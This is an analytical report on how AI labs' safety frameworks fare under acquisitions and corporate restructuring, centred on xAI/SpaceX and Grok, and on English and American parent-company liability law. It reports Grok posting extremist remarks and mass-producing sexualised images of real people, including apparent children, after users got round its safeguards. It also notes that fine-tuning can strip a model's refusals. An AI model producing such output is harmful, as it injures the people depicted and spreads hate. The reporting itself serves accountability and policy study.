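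Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that the founders had spent years negotiating with Google to recover some independence. One of their ideas was a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. Oversight of the lab's ethics went to a board made up mostly of senior Google executives.

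The ban on military use lasted longer, partly because Google's AI Principles contained a similar limit from 2018 until Google dropped it in 2025. Even before then, some staff doubted that Google was keeping its word. *Time* reported that about 200 people at the lab signed a letter in May 2024 calling on Google to end its contracts with military organisations. They could cite the 2014 promise, but they had no contract that let them enforce it.

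DeepMind now rarely makes promises separately from its parent. At least one version of the UK government's list of Seoul signatories has a single entry for both, "Google / Google DeepMind".

### The hospital records

DeepMind also made promises about patient data. Its app Streams alerted doctors to signs of acute kidney injury, and the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million people to test the app. Suleyman, who ran the health work, wrote in July 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services".

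In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google itself. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied the Royal Free arrangement, accused DeepMind of breaking an unconditional promise. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data and that the move would not change how anyone could use it.

Both had a point. No public evidence shows that Google combined the records with people's Google accounts or used them for advertising. But Suleyman had also mentioned Google "products", and once Streams became one, its patient data was, on an ordinary reading of his words, associated with a Google product.

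DeepMind had also appointed a panel of independent reviewers in 2016, who published critical reports on its health work. The panel ended with the move. DeepMind had created it voluntarily and could close it without anyone's permission.

The hospitals' contracts were harder to avoid because Google needed each hospital trust's agreement to take them over. Five trusts had agreed by September 2019, but Yeovil District Hospital declined, so Google did not take over its contract. The contracts also limited what Google could do with the data.

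The main regulatory decision came in July 2017, before the transfer. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free had broken data protection law when it shared the records. The regulator acted against the hospitals because they were legally responsible for the data, even though DeepMind had given the public assurance about Google.

### WhatsApp's privacy promises

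When Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in February 2014, WhatsApp's privacy policy was much stricter than Facebook's. WhatsApp collected little information about its users and promised not to use that information for advertising. Privacy groups asked the FTC to intervene before the sale closed.

That April, Jessica Rich, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to both companies that "regardless of the acquisition, WhatsApp must continue to honor these promises to consumers." To use existing data in ways that contradicted WhatsApp's promises, the companies would first need users' clear consent. For data collected later, Rich recommended letting users opt out.

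Rich warned that a broken promise could count as deception by either company. It could also violate the privacy order that Facebook had accepted in 2012, which carried civil penalties. The parent could therefore be liable for breaking a promise that only its new subsidiary had made. However, this was a warning from FTC staff, not an order.

In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and some other account information with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of the advertising use. Two privacy groups complained to the FTC that this did not meet Rich's demand for clear consent. The FTC never brought a public case over the change. Its 2019 settlement with Facebook arose mainly from other privacy failures, but the privacy programme required by the settlement explicitly covers WhatsApp.

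European authorities did more. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it during the 2014 merger review. Facebook had said it couldn't reliably match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts automatically, though some of its staff knew this was possible. The fine didn't penalize Facebook for breaking the promise to users, and it didn't undo the merger. In 2018 WhatsApp signed an undertaking with the UK data protection regulator not to share users' data with Facebook until it could do so lawfully under the EU's new data protection rules.

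Another WhatsApp promise lasted longer, though it had less legal support. On the day of the sale, co-founder Jan Koum told users they could count on "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication". Meta, formerly Facebook, introduced advertisements only in June 2025, after both founders had left, and put them in a separate tab from users' chats. Koum's wording arguably permits this, but many users had probably understood him to mean no advertisements at all.

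### Why some promises lasted

Specific wording made it easier to notice when a company changed course. Anyone could see that Inflection had missed the deadline for its framework, whereas a promise to scale "responsibly" is almost impossible to test. But specific wording alone did very little to hold companies to their promises. DeepMind moved Streams to Google even though the assurance about patient data was about as clear as a public promise can be.

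Regulators with the right powers made more difference when they were willing to use them. The FTC gave the clearest warning about WhatsApp but didn't follow it up in public. The European Commission imposed a condition on Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker company Fitbit instead of relying on a public assurance. When it approved the purchase in December 2020, it barred Google for ten years from using European users' health data from Fitbit devices for advertising. An independent trustee monitors whether Google complies, and the Commission can fine Google if it doesn't.

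AI safety promises would be harder to protect through merger conditions. The Commission could impose the Fitbit condition because the health data might have strengthened Google's position in advertising. Competition authorities generally can't demand conditions unrelated to competition, and a promise to test models for biological risks usually has no bearing on competition.

People who relied on a promise had the most influence when they could refuse something the buyer needed. Yeovil's hospital could refuse to let its contract move to Google, and Scale's customers could stop sending it work. WhatsApp's users could leave too, but only by giving up the app their friends used. The public relies on a lab to test for catastrophic risks, but it has no contract with the lab, and most people don't know the promise exists.

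A lab that expects to be sold could give an outsider the right to enforce its framework. It could put the testing procedure into contracts with large customers, or make an independent trust a party to the sale agreement. The right would need to survive the sale and require the outsider's consent to any change. Otherwise, the new owner could do what Google was able to do with DeepMind's ethics board.

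If a company buys all the shares of a large frontier developer in California, state law still requires the lab to follow its published framework. But the new owner can have the lab replace that framework with a weaker one, as long as the lab publishes the change and its reasons.

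## Who answers for Grok now that xAI, X and SpaceX are one group?

SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, in February 2026. In June xAI replaced its safety framework with a version that has no numerical risk limits. SpaceX may have played no part in the new wording. Much of it follows the EU Code of Practice, whose safety chapter xAI had signed. The new version is written only on behalf of xAI LLC, one company in a group that also owns a social network, a rocket business and, since August, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

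### A company with several names

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023. According to Quartz, it began as a public-benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, but had dropped that status by May 2024. xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, according to Contrary Research. *xAI Blasts Off* notes that the deal gave Grok a ready-made audience. A holding company, XAI Holdings, then owned both companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

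SpaceX acquired xAI, including X, on 2 February 2026 in an all-share deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined business at $1.25 trillion. *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’* (Condon and O'Brien, 2026) described Musk as joining the two ventures into a single company. In May, Musk said xAI would cease to exist as a separate company.

The xAI name has largely disappeared, but the legal entity seems to have survived. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers, updated days after Musk's statement, still named X.AI LLC as the contracting company. Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* that the business rebranded in July. At that point SpaceXAI was only a trading name of XAI LLC, according to a footnote in the company's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026). SpaceXAI's EU filing shows that the company had also changed its legal name by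 12 August.

In October, after President Trump had called for people to say "Super Intelligence", Musk announced another change, from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI (Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) now name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, which is presumably still the same company.

A company keeps its obligations when it changes its name, so the framework still applies to the former xAI LLC. SpaceX owns that company but has made no promises of its own.

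### What xAI promises

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective from 30 June, covers xAI's "frontier AI models, such as Grok". It concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; people losing control of a model; and harmful manipulation on a large scale. xAI promises a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It also promises to test models before public release and to go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.

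"xAI LLC" is a more exact name than "Google" or "Microsoft", so the promise is harder to read as covering affiliates. The framework mentions X only as a place where xAI watches for public comments that might reveal an incident. It doesn't mention SpaceX or Cursor, and neither SpaceX nor the renamed lab appears to have published a later version.

Other documents from the group define companies more broadly than the framework does. SpaceX's *EU Prospectus Summary* (2026), published the same month as the framework, uses "we" to mean SpaceX and all its consolidated subsidiaries. The October terms of service make a business customer "fully liable" for any affiliate that uses Grok under its order. A similar clause in the framework could have made xAI responsible for how X and Cursor use its models.

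The previous version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, had two risk categories, malicious use and loss of control. It also set two numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. The second limit was lenient, but someone with the test results could tell whether xAI had met it.

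The numbers mattered more once California's SB 53 took effect two days later, because the law penalises large developers that break their own frameworks. Under the December version, releasing a model that answered one in ten of the restricted questions would have been fairly clear evidence of a breach. The June version mentions "risk tiers" and acceptable risk but gives no figures, so the state would have to dispute xAI's judgement. xAI also removed its statement that the framework complies with SB 53, but the law still applies.

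The June version is stricter in one respect. It requires xAI to find every systemic risk acceptable before releasing a model, whereas the December version let xAI release one if the expected benefits outweighed the risks shown by a particular test.

xAI's record on keeping such promises is poor. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, although it had signed the Seoul commitments, Nolan (2025) reported. Around the time California's governor signed SB 53 that autumn, Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported a breach of the company's own policy. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so California couldn't have penalised it under that law. xAI has published more since. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports tests for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation "in accordance with" the framework.

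### The extremist posts of July 2025

In July 2025 Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to PC Gamer, Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please and that users had manipulated it. xAI later apologised and blamed a software update, active for about 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users. xAI removed the code and revised the bot's instructions. Earlier that year Grok had kept bringing up South African racial politics, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions.

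xAI said the July fault lay in software around the bot and not in the underlying model. If so, testing the model before release might not have revealed it. Someone also had to test Grok as it worked on X, reading and answering strangers' posts.

xAI had published only a draft framework at that point. The current version might require a little more, because xAI says it may run extra tests if a model's "use or integrations into xAI's systems materially increase risk". But those tests would look for the four listed risks. Harmful manipulation is the closest of them, and the framework describes it as the misuse of a highly manipulative model in ways that could cause large-scale harm. A bot that shocks people with slurs doesn't fit that description well.

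In the December framework, xAI described Grok's presence on X as a safety measure, because the public could watch the model and xAI could respond quickly. This works for errors that do little harm before someone spots them, but it works badly when a post does harm as soon as it appears.

### The sexualised images

At the end of December 2025, large numbers of people on X began using Grok to undress others in photographs. A user could reply to someone's picture, tag the @grok account and ask it to show the person in a transparent bikini. Grok would post the result publicly.

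The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose study Oregon cites in a lawsuit. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* that the group examined a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million. It estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, about 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children that the researchers identified were still public a week or more later.

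These figures are extrapolations, and not all "sexualised" images are illegal or made without consent. But even if the true total were half the estimate, it would still be well over a million images in eleven days. Reports of suspected child exploitation from xAI and X to the American national clearing house also rose, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January, though these covered more than Grok's images.

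On 14 January X's Safety account announced technical measures to stop @grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Oregon alleges that later tests still produced sexualised images in some circumstances.

The company says the users responsible deliberately broke its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards. A spokesperson said in November that the company had "acted promptly" to tighten protections in Grok Imagine, its image generator. The company says automated filters now check every prompt and every finished image, and that it reports offenders to the police. That may well describe the current system, but the company's account is less convincing as an explanation of what happened in January, when a one-line public reply was often enough.

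Neither version of the framework lists sexual images as a risk. The June text says that severe harms may affect "fundamental rights" and that xAI may assess other risks, so xAI could choose to include sexual images, but it hasn't clearly promised to. The framework also doesn't define "frontier model", so Grok Imagine may not count as one. xAI's filters show how much the choice of risks matters. The framework promises filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons, while Oregon says that Grok Imagine lacked adequate filters.

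California's SB 53 would have been little help either. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and thousands of separate humiliations don't count as one incident.

### Why most regulators went to X

Regulators turned to laws on online platforms, personal data and consumer protection. Those laws largely determined which company they could pursue.

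| Authority | Company addressed | Law | Step taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, UK | X | Online Safety Act | Investigation, January 2026 |
| European Commission | X | Digital Services Act | Formal proceedings, January 2026 |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | X's Irish company | GDPR | Inquiry, February 2026 |
| Information Commissioner's Office, UK | X's Irish company and X.AI LLC | UK data protection law | Investigations, February 2026 |
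| Attorney general, California | xAI | State laws on sexual images and unfair business practices | Investigation and an order to stop, January 2026 |
| Attorney general, Oregon | The lab's LLC, a related corporation, X Corp. and SpaceX | Unlawful Trade Practices Act | Lawsuit, November 2026 |
| Attorney general, New Mexico | Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX | State law | Lawsuit, December 2026 |

The limits of platform law are clearest in Britain. The Online Safety Act covers services on which people share content, so Ofcom, the communications regulator, could investigate X. But Ofcom said in February that, because of how the Act treats chatbots, it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok app. If the same model produced the same illegal image on both services, Ofcom could therefore act only against X.

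The European Commission's case also concerns X. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess serious risks before they add an important feature, and the Commission is examining whether X did so before it deployed Grok's functions. In effect, X had a legal duty to assess a danger that xAI's framework left out. Neither California's SB 53 nor the AI Act's rules for model providers would normally impose such a duty on X, a sister company that had trained no models.

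Data protection law could also apply to the lab, because it covers whoever decides how to use personal data. Canada's privacy commissioner investigated both X and xAI. In the United States, where platforms have broad protection from liability for what their users post, California's attorney general went directly to xAI, whose model made the pictures.

Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster than other jurisdictions by blocking Grok in January until the company offered more safeguards. A block doesn't require anyone to work out which company is responsible. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* listed scrutiny in Ireland, France, Brazil, Britain, Canada and California before SpaceX's share sale, and in June SpaceX still described the investigations as continuing. By then the clearest results were the January restrictions on Grok and the temporary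 loss of some markets.

### Suing the parent and its chief executive

Two American states have since sued SpaceX, which is higher up the group. Oregon and Virginia filed similar cases on 23 November, both under consumer protection laws (Chen, 2026, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*). Oregon mainly claims that the companies misled people about Grok's safety, citing X's stated "zero tolerance" of child sexual exploitation and xAI's own policies. It is seeking a penalty for each violation and a permanent court order.

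A case like this is easier to bring over a broken public assurance than over a safety framework. Oregon has to show that the companies' statements to consumers were misleading, but not that the images were a catastrophic risk or that xAI LLC had promised to test for them.

SpaceX has a fairly obvious defence because it bought xAI and X on 2 February, more than three weeks after the period covered by the study and after X had announced its fix. A parent doesn't usually become liable for what a subsidiary did before the parent bought its shares. The claim against SpaceX is stronger for anything that happened after the purchase, and Oregon's reference to later tests may support that claim.

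New Mexico has added Musk as a defendant. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the complaint, filed on 1 December, accuses Grok's operators of ignoring years of warnings and alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children living in the state. Musk led these businesses before and after the merger, so the date SpaceX bought them matters less to a claim against him. But the state will need evidence of what he personally did or knew, since running a company doesn't make someone liable for everything it does.

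### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX was more open with investors about these images than xAI was in its framework. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended registration document for its June 2026 share sale, warns that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". xAI's new framework, which took effect at the end of that month, doesn't mention such images.

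Securities law requires SpaceX to warn investors about what could cost them money, whereas xAI wrote its framework around the severe risks in the EU Code. But SpaceX disclosed the problem as a financial risk while the lab's main safety document still left it out. This rules out one innocent explanation for the omission, that nobody in the group had recognised the problem.

In the filing, SpaceX also treats the lab and the social network as one business, referring to "our AI products and X platform" and describing the Irish inquiry as concerning "our AI segment". Nobody can fine or sue a segment, which is an accounting category, so the Irish regulator had to name a company. SpaceX also warns that Apple or Google could remove its apps from their stores for breaking store rules. Those rules apply to the app, so the stores could act without finding out which subsidiary trained the model.

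By August SpaceX had set aside $354 million for probable legal losses, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The sum doesn't show how much Grok's deepfakes will cost, because it also covers other disputes, including privacy and patent cases (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*). It also doesn't amount to an admission that SpaceX itself is liable, since group accounts include subsidiaries' losses. SpaceX's shareholders bear those losses even if a court orders only X or xAI to pay.

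### Does the framework reach Cursor?

SpaceX agreed in June to buy Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, for $60 billion in shares (Dina (2026), in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). The deal closed on 14 August, as Moon (2026) also reported in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. Anysphere became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX (Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). That makes it an affiliate of the lab but, as far as the public record shows, not a subsidiary of the lab.

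The two businesses were working together before the purchase closed. The Information reported that they had introduced Grok 4.5 jointly, and the model card describes the model as part of a family "from SpaceXAI and Cursor". According to SpaceXAI, Cursor's contribution included anonymised records of how programmers use its software, which the lab also used to train Grok 4.6. The EU filing for both models nevertheless names only the lab as provider.

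The framework covers Grok 4.5 even when someone uses it in Cursor, because it is still xAI's model. But xAI may not control all of the model's safeguards there. The system prompt is one of the framework's safeguards, and Anysphere can write its own for Cursor. The framework's trigger for extra tests also refers to integrations into "xAI's systems", which on a strict reading excludes Anysphere's product.

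Cursor also has its own models, called Composer. Composer 2, released in March 2026, is based on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released publicly. xAI trained neither model, so the phrase "xAI's frontier AI models" doesn't naturally cover Composer. Moonshot has no control over what Anysphere does with the weights. Anysphere was not among the twelve companies with published safety frameworks in December 2025, so it seems to have brought no framework of its own into the group.

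European law may fill part of this gap. Cursor staff said that the original model accounted for about a quarter of the computing power used for Composer 2. If so, Anysphere used roughly three times as much as Moonshot had used on the original. The European Commission normally treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider once it uses more than a third of the original model's computing power. Anysphere would then have at least the basic duties of a provider in Europe, whatever xAI's framework covers.

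Under California's SB 53, Anysphere would need its own framework if it trained a model above the law's computing threshold, because SpaceX's revenue would make Anysphere a large developer. It would not need one for a coding model below that threshold, even if the model was very good at finding security flaws.

Cursor may not stay below it for long. *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI* (Sunil, 2026) reports the company's statement that SpaceX would give it access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" and the means to build stronger models. SpaceX could have Anysphere adopt the lab's framework before Anysphere trains such a model. SpaceX could also publish a framework in its own name, using the definition of "we" it has already given its investors.

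## Can a parent be liable because it wrote safety policies for the whole group?

In English law, a parent can be liable if it used the policies to take charge of a danger, did so carelessly, and someone was hurt. Oregon and New Mexico are suing SpaceX over Grok under state statutes, but an injured person could sue a parent company for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The parent would then be liable for its own carelessness, so the claimant wouldn't have to get around the rule that each company in a group is a separate legal person.

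English courts developed these principles in cases about asbestos, copper mining and oil spills. Several of the best-known judgments decided only whether a claim could go ahead.

### The asbestos factory at Uxbridge

David Chandler loaded bricks for Cape Building Products, a subsidiary of the asbestos producer Cape, for about 18 months between 1959 and 1962. Dust drifted to where he worked from an open-sided asbestos factory on the same site. About fifty years later he developed asbestosis. By then the subsidiary no longer existed and its insurance had excluded the disease, so he sued the parent. He won at trial, and the Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in *Chandler v Cape plc* (2012).

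Cape had started the asbestos business at Uxbridge before selling it to the subsidiary, and it knew dust was escaping. It also employed a doctor who researched the link between asbestos and lung disease and had discussed a case at Uxbridge with a government inspector. Cape didn't carry out the factory's safety measures itself. But the danger came from the design of the building, and Cape knew more about asbestos than its subsidiary did.

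Lady Justice Arden said that a parent may owe a duty of care to a subsidiary's workers when the two businesses are alike in the relevant respect, the parent knows or should know more than the subsidiary about a safety risk, the parent knows or should know that the subsidiary's way of working is unsafe, and the parent should foresee that the subsidiary or its workers will rely on its knowledge for protection. A claimant can show this reliance even if the parent never intervened in safety policy, for example by showing that it regularly intervened in production or funding. Corporate Law and Governance's *parent company owed duty of care to subsidiary company employee* (2012) quotes Arden "emphatically" rejecting any suggestion that the court was piercing the corporate veil.

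### What Vedanta had told the public

In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), villagers in Zambia sued the company that owned a copper mine and its English parent, Vedanta, claiming that toxic discharges from the mine had polluted their water. Vedanta argued that the claim against it would extend negligence law to a new kind of case.

The UK Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Briggs explained that ordinary negligence principles apply to parent companies, just as they would to an outside consultant who advised the subsidiary. Owning a subsidiary gives the parent an opportunity to take control but no duty to do so. The parent's liability depends on how far it used that opportunity to run, supervise or advise on the activity that caused the harm.

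Lord Briggs described three ways in which group policies could lead to a duty:

- The policies are defective, and a subsidiary causes harm by following them. If Cape had told asbestos subsidiaries around the world to use open-sided factories, he found it hard to see why it would have been less responsible.
- The parent takes active steps, such as training, supervision and enforcement, to make its subsidiaries follow the policies.
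- The parent claims in published material that it supervises its subsidiaries in this way, but doesn't. Its failure to act may then be "the abdication of a responsibility which it has publicly undertaken".

In a report called "Embedding Sustainability", Vedanta had stressed that its board oversaw all its subsidiaries. The report also discussed problems at this mine. Lord Briggs thought Vedanta's published statements were enough by themselves to make the claim arguable.

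That is a low bar. The court hadn't heard witnesses or seen most of the companies' internal documents, and Cambridge University Press' *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (2019) pointed out that the judgment was not a decision on the merits. Vedanta and its subsidiary later settled with more than 2,500 villagers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Vedanta Resources PLC and another (Appellants) v Lungowe and others (Respondents)*. So no court decided whether Vedanta had owed them a duty.

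### Who managed Shell's pipelines?

Two communities in the Niger Delta sued Shell's parent company and its Nigerian subsidiary over oil spills from pipelines the subsidiary operated. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim against the parent. One judge thought issuing mandatory policies for a whole group plainly couldn't mean that the parent had taken control of a subsidiary's operations.

In *Okpabi and others v Royal Dutch Shell plc and another* (2021), the UK Supreme Court allowed the communities' appeal and rejected any general rule that group policies can never create a duty. It also thought the lower court had focused too much on control, since all parents control their subsidiaries in some sense. It considered it more important how far Shell's parent company had taken over or shared the management of the pipelines. A subsidiary can keep formal control of an activity while the parent's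 staff manage it.

Shell's internal rules made this argument plausible. Shell organised its group by business lines that cut across its companies, and a business line generally had to approve a decision before the relevant company formally took it. The court found it arguable that the parent had shared in managing the pipelines and had actively enforced its policies. It did not rule on defective policies or public claims of supervision, because the communities hadn't based their case on either.

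*Okpabi*, like *Vedanta*, only allowed the claims to continue. The communities had filed them in 2015. In June 2025 the High Court ruled on some preliminary questions, including how Nigerian time limits applied to old spills. A full trial is expected in 2027.

### Dyson's suppliers and BHP's dam

*Limbu v Dyson* tests whether these principles extend beyond a corporate group. Twenty-four migrant workers from Nepal and Bangladesh alleged forced labour and abusive conditions at Malaysian factories that made parts for Dyson. An independent supplier ran the factories, but the workers based their claims partly on the labour standards that Dyson's British companies had set for suppliers. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed the case to proceed in England instead of Malaysia. Dyson denied the claims, and the court didn't decide whether Dyson owed the workers a duty. If such a claim succeeded,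 a company that set and enforced safety rules for an outside AI lab might face a similar claim.

The litigation over Brazil's Fundão dam, which collapsed in November 2015 and killed 19 people, has gone further. Samarco, a joint venture between the mining companies BHP and Vale, owned and operated the mine. Serle Court's *Município de Mariana v BHP [2025] EWHC 3001 (TCC)* reports that BHP held its half through a chain of subsidiaries and that there are more than 620,000 claimants. An English judge struck out the claims in 2020, but the Court of Appeal revived them in 2022.

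In November 2025, after a trial in *Município de Mariana v BHP*, the High Court found BHP liable on two grounds, which the judge summarised in a later ruling, O'Farrell (2026). BHP was strictly liable as a "polluter", so the claimants didn't have to prove carelessness, and it was also liable for its own fault. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes the judge's findings that BHP was involved in Samarco's activities "at every level" and had assumed responsibility for assessing and controlling its risks.

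These findings resemble those in *Chandler*, but the judge was applying Brazilian law to Brazilian facts, as Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* stresses. The judgment is therefore of limited help in determining what English negligence law requires of a parent, but it shows that evidence of a parent's risk management can persuade a judge after a full trial as well as at the preliminary stage.

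The Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to appeal in May 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *Where foreign law is fact, is appeal a fiction?* (2026). Fonseca's *Samarco Convicted on Appeal Over the Mariana Dam Collapse* (2026) reports that a Brazilian appeals court convicted Samarco and three of its former managers in September, while BHP and Vale remained acquitted.

### The American question

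*United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) dealt with a narrower question, whether a parent company could be liable for pollution at its subsidiary's plant. CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, had owned a subsidiary that ran a badly polluted chemical plant in Michigan. Under a federal pollution statute, anyone who "operated" such a plant must help pay to clean it up.

The US Supreme Court held that a parent is directly liable if it operated the plant itself, even if the corporate veil isn't pierced (the opinion is on FindLaw). The parent must have managed or directed work related to the pollution, or decisions about complying with environmental rules; running the subsidiary isn't enough. The court treated setting general policies and supervising a subsidiary's budget as normal behaviour for a parent. In *Chandler*, by contrast, Cape's power over its subsidiary's capital spending helped the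 worker's case.

The American court also considered people who hold jobs at both the parent and the subsidiary, whom judges generally presume to be acting for the subsidiary when they do its work. That presumption did not cover one CPC official, who worked only for the parent but had played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's toxic risks. The court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether his work made CPC an operator.

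*Bestfoods* interprets one statute, so it wouldn't decide an ordinary negligence claim over an AI model. Many American states recognise a principle closer to the English one, that someone who undertakes to protect others from a danger must do so with reasonable care. But courts have been cautious about applying it to parent companies. In *Muniz v. National Can Corp.* (1984), workers at a Puerto Rican subsidiary sued the parent over lead exposure. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the parent's general safety guidelines didn't show that it had taken over responsibility for safety at the plant.

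### If Calder Lab releases a harmful model

No court seems to have applied the English cases to an AI group, so we can only infer from the judgments how they would apply. Suppose Calder, the hypothetical parent, publishes an AI standard for all its companies. Its subsidiary Calder Lab releases a model, and someone uses it to make a poison that injures several people in England. English law would normally govern their claims, even if both companies were American.

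The claim against Calder would be fairly strong if the standard was defective. For example, the standard might have told every company to test a model's safeguards before fine-tuning but not afterwards, and Calder Lab might have followed it and released a fine-tuned model that no longer refused dangerous requests. Experiments have shown that even harmless training data can have this effect, so the injured people could argue that Calder should have known that testing only before fine-tuning was not enough. The lab's compliance would help their case against Calder because it would connect the error in the standard to the release.

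Calder might also owe a duty if it enforced the standard. Suppose its central safety office trained the lab's reviewers, audited their results and had to approve each launch. If the office approved this model without reading the test results, Calder would struggle to argue that safety was the lab's responsibility. Google and Microsoft have central reviews like this, but many of the teams under review belong to the same company as the reviewers. That company is then responsible for its own staff's mistakes, so a claimant doesn't need to rely on *Vedanta*. *Vedanta* matters more when a central office reviews a subsidiary, such as Microsoft's LinkedIn.

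If Calder did none of this but told the public that its safety office supervised every model its companies released, the injured people could rely on that statement. Such a statement would have to be fairly specific. SpaceX's prospectus uses "we" for all its subsidiaries, but that probably isn't enough, because defining a word doesn't amount to claiming that SpaceX supervises the testing of Grok. Vedanta's report was more specific, since it described board oversight and discussed the mine in question.

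For Google DeepMind, shared management may be a stronger argument under *Okpabi* than group-wide policies, because the lab's management seems to cut across several companies. If managers at Google LLC decide how researchers at DeepMind Technologies test a model, Google LLC arguably shares in managing that work. It would be harder to hold Alphabet liable. Sundar Pichai runs both Google and Alphabet, but under the approach in *Bestfoods* an American court would presume that he was acting for Google when he approved a Google launch. Also, the Alphabet directors on the AGI Futures Council only give advice.

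One part of *Chandler* would help parents of AI labs. Cape knew more about asbestos than its subsidiary did, whereas an AI lab usually knows more about its models than its holding company does. A parent with no AI experts could say that nobody relied on its expertise. That argument would be weaker for a parent that had bought a small start-up and placed it under a large central safety team.

Even if Calder owed a duty, the claimants would have to prove that it was careless and that its carelessness caused their injuries. Calder would reply that a criminal made the poison and could have found the instructions elsewhere. The criminal's involvement isn't necessarily a complete defence. Lord Briggs traced the principles in *Vedanta* back to *Dorset Yacht* (1970), in which young offenders escaped from their supervisors and damaged several yachts. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could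 owe the yachts' owners a duty, even though the offenders did the damage deliberately. But the supervisors were in charge of a few boys on an island near the yachts, while a chatbot may have millions of users.

Liability also depends on the kind of harm, because negligence law mainly covers physical injury, recognised psychiatric illness and damage to property. It usually doesn't compensate people for distress alone, so many of the people Grok digitally undressed would need a different claim, perhaps under privacy or data protection law.

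### Is it safer for a parent to say nothing?

If enforcing a safety policy can make a parent liable, a cautious lawyer might advise it not to have one. Soon after the *Vedanta* judgment, Hughes-Jennett and Hood (2019) warned that liability for active steps could dissuade businesses from implementing group-wide policies. AI groups could respond the same way. Calder might leave safety to the lab, call its company-wide standard "guidance", and make sure its central office never formally approved anything.

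Not publishing a safety policy wouldn't protect a parent that still managed the activity. Chandler complained mainly about what Cape had failed to do, and he didn't have to show that Cape had dictated the subsidiary's safety policy. A parent that chose its lab's launch dates, controlled its computing budget and knew about a dangerous test result could be in a similar position to Cape's. Without a published policy, the injured people would have less evidence when they first sued, but internal emails and minutes might provide more if the case went ahead.

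Some legal advice after *Vedanta* favoured more openness. Mondaq's *Vedanta v Lungowe issues in cross border compliance* recommends that parents be transparent about how much control they have and remove systemic errors from their guidelines. A parent should also say so if a subsidiary has technical expertise it lacks. An accurate statement that Calder doesn't review the lab's models would make a claim based on public assurances difficult. Customers and regulators would also know not to rely on Calder for that review.

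The objection is still right about a parent that is willing to stay out of its lab's work altogether. Lord Briggs accepted that some parents are merely passive investors, and nothing in these cases requires them to become more involved. That gives a parent a reason to stay out even if it would have been a useful check on the lab. But few large AI groups have a parent that could do so. Google has built Gemini into many of its products, so it can hardly leave decisions about the model entirely to someone else. A careful review probably protects a parent in that position better than no review, because the parent is likely to be involved in the launch either way.

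### Compensation without enforcement

A negligence claim requires an injury. If Calder Lab skipped every test its framework required and the model it released hurt nobody, the lab would have broken its promise, but no one would have a negligence claim. Calder's group might have to compensate injured people even if it followed its own standard exactly, if that standard was defective. A court would treat a safety framework as evidence of what the companies knew and what precautions they thought reasonable, not as rules to enforce.

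Courts usually award a successful claimant money rather than ordering the parent to test its next model. A large award would give Calder a strong reason to improve its tests, and its insurers might require it to. However, the threat of liability is weakest for the disasters that frontier frameworks are meant to prevent, because the damage could exceed everything the group owns. Chandler could sue the parent after his employer had ceased to exist, but a large enough disaster might bankrupt the parent.

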